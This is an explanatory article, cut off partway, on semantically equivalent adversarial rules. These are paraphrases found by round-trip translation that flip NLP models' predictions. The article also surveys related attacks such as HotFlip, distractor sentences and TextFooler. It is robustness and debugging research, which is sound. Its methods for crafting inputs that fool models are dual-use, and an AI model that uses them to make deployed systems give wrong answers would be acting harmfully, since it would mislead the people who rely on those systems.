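# Semantically equivalent adversarial rules: finding and repairing language-model failures with round-trip translation

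## Oversensitivity and the models that were tested

A semantically equivalent adversarial rule, or SEAR, is a search-and-replace edit that keeps the meaning of a sentence but makes a language-processing model give a different, wrong answer. For example, replacing "movie" with "film" in a review can change the model's answer. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed finding such rules automatically. Their method paraphrases many sentences by translating them into another language and back, keeps the paraphrases that change the model's prediction, and generalizes the edits behind them. They meant it mainly to help people find a model's faults before putting it to use.

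One of the tested models takes a paragraph and a question and returns an answer from the paragraph. In one example, the paragraph says that several high-profile cases in the United States have led to closer scrutiny of teacher misconduct. The model correctly returns "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" for the question "What has been the result of this publicity?" but returns "teacher misconduct" for "What's been the result of this publicity?" The second answer is wrong because it implies that the publicity led to the misconduct.

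This fault is oversensitivity, a model's tendency to change its prediction when the input changes but its meaning does not. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had contrasted it with overstability, where a model misses a change that does alter the meaning. In their example, one sentence says that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and another says that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. An overstable model treats these similar-looking sentences as the same, though they state different facts. A model can have both faults, and the one that failed on "What's" does.

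### Why a good test score can hide it

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held out from training, but these generally come from the same source as the training examples. For *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which is the source of the publicity question, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired online workers in the United States and Canada to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. All the workers had the same instructions and used the same web form. The researchers then split the articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. A phrasing that these workers seldom used is about equally rare in the training and test sets, so a model could get it wrong nearly every time and still score almost as well.

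Accuracy would miss some of the problem even with more varied questions, because each question appears in only one wording. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and again gets 70 right after someone rewords them all. Up to 30 right answers may have become wrong while the same number of wrong answers became right, and only a question-by-question comparison would show this. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues also cited earlier research in which practitioners consistently overestimated how well their models would generalize. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that aggregate accuracy can mask instability across equivalent phrasings in current language models too, and recommends testing on paraphrased inputs.

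### Small changes in images and in text

Much of the work on tiny changes that fool a model began with image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can add a little noise to every pixel, measure the total, and keep it below what the eye can detect. A change that small leaves the picture showing the same thing, so nobody has to check this separately.

Text has no equivalent of this, because words don't vary by small degrees as shades of grey do. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) state in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that imperceptible noise is impossible in text. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while contracting "What has" to "What's", an edit of about the same size, leaves the meaning unchanged. Jia and Liang recognized that the true counterpart of image noise would be a paraphrase, but they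 decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and accurate automatic paraphrasing was hard.

Anyone who wants to demonstrate oversensitivity in text has to show that the model's prediction changed and that the meaning of the text stayed the same. The first is easy to check by querying the model. Most of the difficulty lies in the second, which takes a judgement from a person or from a score that stands in for one.

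Failures on text are more likely to matter in ordinary use than failures on images, because people type "What's" all the time, while carefully computed pixel noise hardly ever occurs unless someone is attacking the system. Ribeiro and colleagues regard such noise as more of a security concern than a bug.

### Earlier attacks on text

Changing single characters is one way to try to preserve meaning, on the theory that readers can see past a typo. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) use the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect its error, to estimate which character swap would do the most damage. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved a classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. Ribeiro and colleagues object that such edits can make a sentence nonsensical. In their example, changing "has" to "haL"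 in the publicity question produces the same wrong answer as using "What's". Ebrahimi and colleagues do have some evidence that people can still understand the altered text, since the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on news items changed this way. But those readers were sorting news into four broad topics, which people can do even when many individual words are damaged, so the result is weaker evidence about questions where every word may count.

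Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words. They agreed that these swaps could change the meaning, since changing "good" to "bad" in a review ought to change the prediction. They therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and left very common function words untouched. Under these limits they found only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Excluding function words probably made them miss many others, because many of the later rewrite rules involve words like "what", "has" and "is".

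Jia and Liang left the question unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. In their example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence is about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", which changes the model's answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This drop is far larger than the effect of any single rewrite rule (those that Ribeiro and colleagues list each overturn roughly 1% to 4% of correct predictions), but it measures overstability, in which models treat a sentence about something else as if it answered the question.

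Zhao and colleagues came closer to paraphrase. They trained one network to turn vectors into fluent sentences and another to map a sentence back to its vector. To attack a classifier, they sample vectors from a gradually widening neighbourhood around the original sentence's vector and turn each into a sentence. They stop once some of these sentences change the prediction, and keep the one whose vector is nearest the original. The sentences are readable, but sentences with nearby vectors can differ in meaning. Starting from "The man is walking his dog", the search produced "The man is walking by the dog" against one classifier and "A man is winning a race" against another. The paper on rewrite rules criticises Zhao's method for this, and Singh co-wrote both papers.

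### Black-box access

Ribeiro and colleagues treat every model as a black box. They send it inputs and observe its predictions, without using its weights or gradients. HotFlip needs gradients, so it requires access to the model's internals. Gradients make the search faster because one backward pass estimates the effect of every possible character swap, while a black-box method has to try its candidates one at a time. One of Jia and Liang's attacks, which adds strings of arbitrary words, falls between the two because it needs the model's probabilities over possible answers, not only its final answer.

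For debugging, the weaker requirement is worth the extra queries because the same procedure then runs unchanged on systems with very different internals, such as the three that Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

### The three systems

**Reading comprehension.** The model that failed on "What's" is BiDAF, short for Bi-Directional Attention Flow. A paragraph and a question go in, and a stretch of text from the paragraph comes out. SQuAD supplies the data, 107,785 questions whose answers are all such stretches. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, describe how it gets from one to the other:

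1. The network turns each word of the paragraph and of the question into a vector, using both its spelling and a pre-trained table of word vectors, and then adjusts each vector to the words around it.
2. It computes a similarity score for every pairing of a paragraph word with a question word, which gives a grid of numbers.
3. From the grid it derives weights in both directions, for the question words most relevant to each paragraph word and for the paragraph words most relevant to the question.
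4. Further layers combine all this into two probability distributions over the paragraph, p¹ for the word where the answer starts and p² for the word where it ends. The system returns the stretch from word k to word l, with k no later than l, for which p¹(k) × p²(l) is largest.

Each question word has its own column in the grid, so changing one of them can shift the weights for every word in the paragraph. Training raises the probability of the correct start and end for the question as written, but it doesn't require the network to give the same answer to two wordings of a question. On SQuAD's hidden test set, a single BiDAF model matched a human-written answer exactly 68.0% of the time and had an F1 score of 77.3. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the version in AllenNLP, an open-source library from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

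**Visual question answering.** The next system takes an image, a question about it and four possible answers, and picks one of the four. *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) introduced both the dataset and the model. An image-recognition network first condenses the image into a vector. A recurrent network then reads that vector, followed by the question one word at a time, and at each word it recalculates how much weight to give each region of the image. It picks the answer that is most probable given the image and the question. The model was right 55.6% of the time overall, compared with 96.6% for people and 25% for guessing.

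A good part of that performance comes from the wording alone. On questions with written answers, a simpler version of the network chose correctly 46.2% of the time with the image blanked out, compared with about 54% for the full model with the image. People guessing without the image scored 35.3%. The network had evidently learned which answers tend to go with which questions. This heavy reliance on the question makes it a good candidate for testing sensitivity to phrasing.

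Ribeiro and colleagues used only the part of the dataset with written answers, whose questions begin with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". Questions beginning with "which" belong to a separate task, where the answer is a region of the image. The model they tested had therefore never trained on a "which" question, although many of its "what" questions could have been asked with "which" instead.

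**Sentiment analysis.** The last system labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It is a fastText classifier, which *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) proposed as a simple and very fast baseline. It averages the vectors for all the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence, then passes the average to a linear classifier. It ignores word order except within those pairs.

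"This film is wonderful" has four words and three pairs of adjacent words, so the model averages seven vectors. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes three of them, one for the word itself and two for the pairs that contain it. If the training reviews used "film" more in praise and "movie" more in complaint, the new vectors could pull the average toward the negative side even though "wonderful" is still there.

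The training data are sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, gathered 10,662 of these sentences and gave each one the label of its review, so a lukewarm sentence from a favourable review counts as positive. Ribeiro and colleagues tested on sentences from another film site, IMDB. Kotzias (2015), in *Sentiment Labelled Sentences*, provides 500 positive and 500 negative ones, chosen to be clearly one or the other. This setup imitates a common situation, in which a developer trains a model on a public dataset and then applies it to somewhat different text. Some of the model's fragility may come from the change of source, though the clear-cut test sentences should be easier to classify.

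Ribeiro and colleagues call all three systems state of the art, which was a slight overstatement even in 2018. Gardner, Grus and colleagues (2018), in *AllenNLP*, date BiDAF's lead on SQuAD to early 2017, and by that summer Jia and Liang were citing a best F1 score of 84.7, seven points above the single BiDAF model. BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters, and each of the three systems learned one narrow task from one dataset, whereas a present-day language model handles all three tasks and many others. Their failures may therefore not occur in current models. However, newer models are still sensitive to wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight of them on rephrased benchmark problems and found that, for the strongest, a score from a single phrasing tends to overstate robustness.

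## Paraphrasing a sentence by translating it out and back

Searching for oversensitivity automatically requires rewordings and an estimate of how well each one keeps the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues get both by translating a sentence into another language, called the pivot language, and back. The result tends to be close to the original but in slightly different words, and the translation models assign a probability to every version they could have produced.

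A translation model's probability reflects both meaning and fluency, because the model also learns in training which sequences of English words are likely. It therefore penalizes unnatural sentences. Measuring the similarity of sentence vectors would have been simpler, but it does not explicitly penalize such sentences.

### Two phrases with one translation

The idea predates neural translation. In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) collected English paraphrases from the English and German proceedings of the European Parliament, because translated texts are plentiful while pairs of English texts with the same content are scarce. The German phrase "unter Kontrolle" corresponds to "under control" in one pair of sentences and to "in check" in another. Two English phrases that share a translation probably mean the same thing, so "in check" becomes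 a candidate paraphrase of "under control".

A phrase usually has several translations, and each of those has several translations back. The probability that phrase e₁ has the paraphrase e₂ adds up all the routes through a foreign phrase f:

p(e₂ | e₁) = Σ_f p(e₂ | f) · p(f | e₁)

Both factors come from counting how often the phrases line up in the translated texts. Suppose "under control" is translated as "unter Kontrolle" 80% of the time and as "im Griff" 20% of the time. Suppose also that "in check" is the English translation of "unter Kontrolle" 10% of the time and of "im Griff" 30% of the time. The probability of paraphrasing "under control" as "in check" is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

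The assumption behind the formula often fails. "At work" can refer to a place or to an activity, and its list of paraphrases mixed "at the workplace" with "operate" and "held". The list for "crystal clear" included "very unclear". The researchers had corrected the word alignments behind these lists by hand, so faulty alignment software didn't cause these errors.

Bannard and Callison-Burch put the top-ranked paraphrases of 46 phrases into real sentences and asked two native speakers to judge them. With automatic alignments, 64.5% of the paraphrases kept the meaning and 48.9% kept both the meaning and the grammar. The share that kept both rose to 55.0% when they added French, Spanish and Italian as pivots. It reached 57.0% when they allowed only paraphrases that shared the German phrase used in the translation of the test sentence, which avoided mixing different senses of a phrase.

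### From phrases to whole sentences

Paraphrasing with a phrase table mostly ignores the sentence around each phrase. Neural translation models process the whole sentence before translating any of it, and *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata, 2017) uses them for pivoting instead. In these models, an encoder network turns the source sentence into vectors. A decoder network then writes the translation one word at a time, at each step giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

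The simplest neural round trip translates an English sentence E₁ into a single French sentence F, then translates F into a new English sentence E₂. The probability of the paraphrase is P(E₂ | F), which doesn't include E₁, so anything F leaves out is lost. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, give an example with Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". "She went to the store" becomes "O mağazaya gitti", which can be correctly translated back as "He went to the store", so two correct translations can produce a wrong paraphrase.

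Translating from English straight into English would avoid this loss, and a model trained on many languages can do it. But Thompson and Post note that such a model mostly returns copies or near copies of its input. They had to penalize it for repeating word sequences from the original before it produced useful paraphrases.

Mallinson and colleagues kept the detour and used many pivot sentences at once:

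1. The forward model produces the K most probable French translations, F₁ to F_K.
2. Each translation gets a weight equal to its probability given the original, P(Fᵢ | E₁). The weights are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. A decoder runs on each French sentence, and each gives its own probabilities for the next English word. The system takes the weighted average: P(next word = w) = Σᵢ P(Fᵢ | E₁) · P(w | words so far, Fᵢ).
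4. If there is a second pivot language, the system does the same there and takes the plain average of the two results.
5. The chosen word goes back to all the decoders as context for the next one. The probability of the whole paraphrase, P(E₂ | E₁), is the product of the averaged probabilities of its words.

Suppose two French translations have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the English so far is "The weather is". The first decoder gives "great" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.3, so the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. A poor translation with a low weight has little effect on this average, but it would spoil every paraphrase if it were the only pivot.

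This method averages over the French versions at every word, so it isn't quite the neural equivalent of the 2005 formula, which works out each complete route and then adds the routes together. An English sentence can therefore score fairly well by following one French version at the start and another at the end, even if neither supports all of it.

Mallinson and colleagues compared their probabilities with human ratings of 26,455 pairs of paraphrases, each rated by five people. Using 200 pivots instead of one raised the rank correlation from 0.29–0.34 to 0.46–0.53, depending on the languages. German and Czech together did best, but extra languages contributed little, since Czech alone reached 0.52.

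An earlier phrase-based score had a correlation of 0.41 on the same ratings. The two scores were trained on different texts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using a neural method. But the neural score with one pivot did worse than the phrase-based score, which suggests that most of the advantage came from using multiple pivots.

A correlation of 0.53 still leaves plenty of disagreement with people's judgments, and these pairs ranged from single words to short expressions. The evidence on full sentences is a ranking test, in which people gave the neural paraphrases a better average rank (1.83) than phrase-based ones (2.26) and a slightly better rank than human-written ones (2.00). Mallinson and colleagues attribute that last result to typos and bad grammar in two of the three human collections. Their sample neural paraphrases also contain some serious errors. "60% of the land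 is desert" became "60% of the desert is desert", and a report that President Bush "seemed opposed" to an idea lost the word "seemed".

### Making the probabilities comparable

Ribeiro and colleagues adopted this model but couldn't use its probabilities directly. They needed one cutoff that would work for every sentence, but a paraphrase's probability depends heavily on how many other good paraphrases the sentence has. The probabilities of all possible outputs for a sentence add up to 1, so an excellent paraphrase can get a large share if it is the only one, but gets a modest share if there are four others as good.

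The slides from Ribeiro and colleagues' talk illustrate this with two short inputs, "good movie" and "good":

| Original | Output of the round trip | Probability | Divided by the original's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
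| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" has a raw probability of 0.20 when the original text is "good" and 0.10 when it is "good movie". A cutoff of 0.15 would accept the edit for "good" and reject it for "good movie".

The solution is to compare each paraphrase with a sentence that certainly has the right meaning, namely the original. One can think of the probability of a paraphrase x′ as a raw score w(x′, x) divided by Z(x), the total of the raw scores of all possible outputs for x. Z(x) causes the problem, because it differs from sentence to sentence. The original's own probability, P(x | x), contains the same Z(x), so dividing one by the other removes it:

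P(x′ | x) / P(x | x) = w(x′, x) / w(x, x)

The same edit now gets the same score for "great movie" (0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29) and "great" (0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29).

The ratio can exceed 1, because the models sometimes find a paraphrase more probable than the original. No paraphrase can be closer in meaning to a sentence than the sentence itself, so Ribeiro and colleagues cap the ratio. The result is the semantic score:

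S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x | x) is fixed for any one sentence, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the paraphrases, except for ties at the cap. If the translation models give a bad paraphrase a higher probability than a good one, the bad one will usually get a higher semantic score too.

### The translation models and the threshold

Ribeiro and colleagues trained four translation models, to and from Portuguese and French, with the default settings of the free toolkit OpenNMT-py. They used 2 million sentence pairs for Portuguese and 1 million for French, taken from the European Parliament, news and other sources. These training sets were small even then; Mallinson and colleagues had used 39 million pairs for French alone. Parliamentary speeches and news also differ a lot from questions about photographs and informal film reviews, which probably made the paraphrases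 worse.

The system generates paraphrases with beam search, which builds many sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial sentences at each step. It tries the paraphrases on the model under test until one changes the prediction or the semantic score falls below a threshold, τ. A paraphrase that scores at or above τ counts as equivalent in meaning.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ with the help of online workers, who judged whether candidate paraphrases meant the same as the originals. Any threshold splits the candidates into two groups, one above it and one below. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest entropy, which is zero when all the verdicts in a group agree and highest when they are evenly split. This threshold was 0.0008, and they used it in all their later experiments.

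At that threshold, a paraphrase can be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original and still count as equivalent. The slides also list "Movie good" as an output for "Good movie", with a probability of 0.001. Its semantic score is 0.001 / 0.35, or about 0.003, which is more than three times the threshold. Taken at face value, these numbers mean the system would accept "Movie good" as equivalent.

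A low threshold can still make sense, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, so each departure from the original multiplies the score by another fraction. If each replaced word divides the score by ten, a paraphrase with three replaced words scores 0.001 and passes, while one with four scores 0.0001 and fails. A threshold of 0.1 would allow only one replacement, even if further replacements were good.

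Minimizing entropy finds the best available threshold, but it doesn't ensure that nearly all candidates above it are equivalent to the original sentence. The threshold is best seen as a coarse filter for removing clearly bad candidates. Ranking by score then puts the better ones first, and people make the final judgement on both individual paraphrases and the rules derived from them.

### What the generator tends to get wrong

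**Round-trip translation keeps the structure of the sentence.** The paraphrases that changed a prediction differed from the original by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for film reviews. When people tried to fool the same models, their rewordings differed by an average of 18.1 and 43.3 characters. One person turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point", which the generator would almost never produce. The structure survives because a decoder follows its source sentence fairly closely, and French and Portuguese order their words much as English does. The threshold also favors small changes, since each changed word lowers the score and a thorough rewrite changes many.

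The choice of pivot language involves a trade-off between reliability and variety. *Multilingual Whispers* (Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk, 2019) found neural round trips to be a fairly robust source of paraphrases, especially through related languages, while unrelated languages tend to give more varied results. French and Portuguese favour reliability over variety. The method can therefore find failures caused by small edits, but if it finds none, the model could still fail when someone rearranges the sentence.

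**The score favours common words.** Suppose the round trip returns "dreadful" unchanged with probability 0.05 and turns it into "terrible" with probability 0.30. The ratio is 6, so the cap applies and "terrible" gets a perfect score as a paraphrase of "dreadful". Now suppose the round trip returns "terrible" unchanged with probability 0.50 and turns it into "dreadful" with probability 0.01. "Dreadful" then scores only 0.02 as a paraphrase of "terrible", although the words are equally close in meaning in both directions.

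Unusual wording in the original sentence also raises the score of every alternative, because the score is divided by P(x | x), which is small for a sentence that rarely comes back unchanged from the round trip. Mallinson and colleagues had used a different correction in one of their experiments. They divided P(E₂ | E₁) by P(E₂ | E₁) + P(E₂ | E₂), which allows for how rare the paraphrase is instead of the original. With the numbers above, it would score "dreadful" to "terrible" at 0.38 and "terrible" to "dreadful" at 0.17, a much smaller gap.

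**It penalizes changes of preposition too little.** Swapping "on" for "in" is a small edit with a high probability, but it can change what a question is about, and people later rejected rules of this kind. This may be partly because the Portuguese preposition "em" covers both "in" and "on", so the difference may be lost when a sentence is translated into Portuguese and back.

Paraphrasing by round-trip translation works badly on long text, so Ribeiro and colleagues restrict it to single sentences. If each word has a 90% chance of coming back unchanged, a 20-word sentence comes back intact about 12% of the time, but a 200-word text does so less than once in a billion attempts. For long text, the semantic score is therefore a ratio of two tiny probabilities, and small errors on individual words can add up to a large error in the score.

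### Round trips with large language models

The code for the 2018 method, *sears*, comes with the trained translation models, but it depends on software versions as old as PyTorch 0.2.0. Anyone repeating the work today would more likely use a large language model to translate. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) use Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. They prompt it to translate the text into a language picked at random from Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic, then prompt it again to translate the result back into English, with instructions each time to return only the translation. *M-GATE* (2026) uses almost the same pair of prompts, one sentence at a time, with the same model translating in both directions.

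Three people rated 100 of Frank and Afli's English round trips fairly highly, with averages of 4.10 out of 5 for preserving the meaning while making the intended change and 4.40 for fluency. The first rating had a standard deviation of 1.16, so a fair number of outputs must have scored well below the average. For Spanish originals, the average was only 3.63. The model also returned the text unchanged in 5.51% of cases, which are useless for testing sensitivity to wording.

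Language models don't always beat dedicated translation systems at this. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, sent Reddit comments through ten languages with several systems. They compared the results with the originals by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when an embedding model places two texts close together:

| System | Method | Similarity to the original |
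|---|---|---|
| DeepL | round trip | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | round trip | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | round trip | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | direct request for a paraphrase | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| MarianMT | round trip | 0.48 |
| GPT-4-turbo | round trip | 0.15 |

GPT-4-turbo's outputs were on average more than twice as long as the originals, so they probably contained material that wasn't a translation. Asking GPT-4 directly for a paraphrase changed more of the words than a round trip did, but the results were less similar to the originals. The more conservative round trip therefore has an advantage for finding oversensitivity.

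Length has become less of an obstacle to round-trip translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent passages of several sentences through four languages in a row before returning them to English. Another language model scored the errors, with 80 as the pass mark for a faithful translation. On chains of widely used languages, such as Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish, Gemini-3-Flash passed on 97.0% of passages. On chains that included languages with little training data, such as Quechua and Amharic, its pass rate fell to 59.2%, and the next best model's was 32.0%. Informal writing was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 30.8% across models, compared with 61.5% for passages that tested literal meaning. Film reviews are often informal, so they may remain difficult to paraphrase this way.

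Round-trip translation also still tends to produce common wording. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, translated text written by recent language models into Japanese and back, using NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model. The returned text had fewer word pairs that never occur in a reference collection of human writing. This was useful to them because they wanted an ordinary version of each sentence to compare with the model's style. But a search for failures that relies on round-trip translation will seldom produce rare but legitimate phrasings.

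In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) write a language model's round trip as a sum over all possible intermediate sentences, which is the 2005 formula with sentences in place of phrases. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's translations can vary a great deal when it picks words at random according to their probabilities, while Google Translate gives nearly the same output each time. Random choice can therefore produce many paraphrases of a single sentence, but Frank and Afli switch it off, so they get essentially one paraphrase from each pivot language.

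These newer pipelines usually lack a counterpart to the semantic score. They check meaning with human ratings, a second language model or vector similarity, and often only as an average over a sample. An average of 4.10 shows that the method generally works, but not whether a particular paraphrase is equivalent to its original, which is what matters when that paraphrase changes a prediction. With an open-weight model, a researcher could still compute the semantic score by sampling a set of translations and averaging the probabilities of the original and the paraphrase over them. But the threshold of 0.0008 would not apply, because Ribeiro and colleagues fitted it to the probabilities of their four models.

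## When a paraphrase that changes the prediction counts as equivalent

A semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA, is a paraphrase that meets two conditions: it means the same as the original sentence, and the model gives a different prediction for it. For a model f, a sentence x and a paraphrase x′, Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

SEA(x, x′) = 1[SemEq(x, x′) ∧ f(x) ≠ f(x′)]

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the expression equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. SemEq(x, x′) is the judgement that the two sentences are equivalent. The automatic search approximates this judgement using the semantic score and its threshold, τ, while in the experiments people make the judgement themselves.

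The formula doesn't depend on the correct answer. If a model gets x wrong and x′ right, x′ is still a SEA and the model is still oversensitive. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted every adversary to produce a mistake, so they used only sentences that the model had got right. This works for multiple choice and sentiment labels, where only one answer is correct. In reading comprehension, a changed answer may not be clearly wrong. BiDAF answered "chum salmon" to "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" but "keta" when "What is" was changed to "What's". The fish's scientific name is Oncorhynchus keta, so the second answer is not plainly absurd.

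### The search

The system tries a sentence's paraphrases on the model from highest to lowest semantic score, so the first one to change the prediction is the best-scoring adversary. The system can stop there if one adversary is enough, or continue and collect several to derive rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the search with a question about a photograph. Their slides add one paraphrase that left the answer unchanged:

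| Question, in order of score | Change from the original | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the tray? | none | Pink |
| What colour is the tray? | British spelling | Green |
| Which color is the tray? | "Which" for "What" | Green |
| What color is it? | pronoun for "the tray" | Green |
| What color is tray? | "the" left out | Pink |
| How color is tray? | "How" for "What", and "the" left out | Green |

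A search for a single adversary would have stopped at "colour". Ribeiro and colleagues consider the "colour" and "Which" versions equivalent to the original. They regard "What color is it?" as close enough to be useful, although the reader must know which object "it" refers to. They reject "How color is tray?" as ungrammatical. Dropping "the" from the question did not change the model's answer but a British spelling did, so how odd a sentence looks to a person is a poor guide to whether it will change the model's answer.

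In their search for adversaries, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a paraphrase as equivalent if it scored at least 0.0008. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes the same search but gives the minimum score as 0.8, a thousand times as high. At 0.8 the search would miss most adversaries, since even "great movie" scores only 0.29 as a paraphrase of "good movie".

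### Edits that should change the answer

Like an adversarial edit, a counterfactual edit is a small, fluent change that alters the prediction. Madsen and colleagues explain that a counterfactual edit also changes the correct answer, while an adversarial edit does not. If someone replaces "tray" with "napkin" and the napkin is green, the model should change its answer from pink to green.

Surface similarity doesn't reliably show whether a paraphrase is equivalent. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the example "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" in *SECA*, a method for finding rephrasings that make language models answer wrongly. Changing 2p to 3p alters one character but changes the answer from 12 to 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks much less like the original but has the same answer.

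Wrongly treating a paraphrase as equivalent can cause correct behaviour to be reported as a bug. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found cases of this in TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms. TextFooler changed a film review's "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but most readers would also call the altered review negative.

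### Same meaning, same answer or same rating

People may call two sentences equivalent if the sentences mean the same thing, have the same correct answer in a given task, or are rated as the same by crowd workers. These standards often agree, but not always.

Sameness of meaning is the hardest requirement to define. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that logic requires paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning, while linguists usually accept approximately the same meaning. They take the looser view and count "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases, even though "cram in" implies a complaint. They list 25 kinds of edit that can produce such pairs, and they had two annotators judge ten examples of each. The annotators accepted all the examples of ellipsis, 95% of the synonym swaps and 70% of the changes of tense, but only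 30% of the pairs that swap a device for its operator, such as "The pilot took off" and "The plane took off". Agreement between the annotators was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even two people with the same instructions sometimes disagreed about what counts as a paraphrase.

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a write-up of a Stanford reading group's discussion, Nie (2019) makes this an objection to the method. Linguists have no precise and objective definition of meaning, and two sentences can have the same effect on a task without being synonymous. Nie notes that, in practice, "equivalent" here means whatever the crowd workers judged equivalent.

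One approach is to define sameness of meaning by entailment. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, count two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use the same test, with a language model to check entailment in each direction.

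This is more exact, but it fits statements better than questions, because a question is neither true nor false. For questions, one could instead ask whether every complete answer to one also answers the other. Entailment can also depend on background knowledge. "In Fort Lauderdale" entails "in Fort Lauderdale, Florida" only for someone who knows where the city is, and the model that Nighojkar and Licato used as a checker rejected that pair. The same model accepted "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, although only the first is an idiom for wishing someone luck.

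The objection matters most in borderline cases. "What has" and "What's" clearly mean the same thing, so a model that changes its prediction when one replaces the other has a fault under any reasonable definition. For looser edits, the number of adversaries depends on how strictly the judges assess equivalence.

Whether two texts have the **same correct answer** is easier to check than whether they have the same meaning, but the two tests can disagree. "The movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller" are both positive, but they differ in meaning. Morris and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

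For debugging, a paraphrase must keep both the meaning and the correct answer of the original. If the correct answer changes, a changed prediction may not be an error. Even when the answer stays the same, a change in meaning may make the new prediction an ordinary error on a different sentence, which doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording. Liang and colleagues therefore require two-way entailment, no added information, no missing information, the same meaning and the same correct answer.

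Ribeiro and colleagues finally relied on crowd ratings to judge equivalence, and two of the pairs their raters accepted show how much a paraphrase can differ from the original and still count as equivalent.

One person changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" Without the photograph, these are different questions, because the longer one excludes any suitcase on the floor. The edit would also violate Liang and colleagues' ban on added information. But the raters could see the photograph, and if every suitcase in it was on the shelf, both questions had the same correct answer. If another suitcase had been on the floor, the edit would have changed the correct answer, making it a counterfactual.

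The algorithm changed "Today the graphics are crap" to "Today, graphics are bullshit". Both sentences are clearly negative, so the correct label stays the same, but it is less clear that they mean the same thing. "Crap" mostly means poor quality, while "bullshit" often suggests nonsense or dishonesty. Dropping "the" may matter more, since "the graphics" are those of the work under review and "graphics" could be graphics in general. The raters accepted the paraphrase, which suggests that they applied something like Bhagat and Hovy's approximate standard.

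### Defining robustness by linguistic rules

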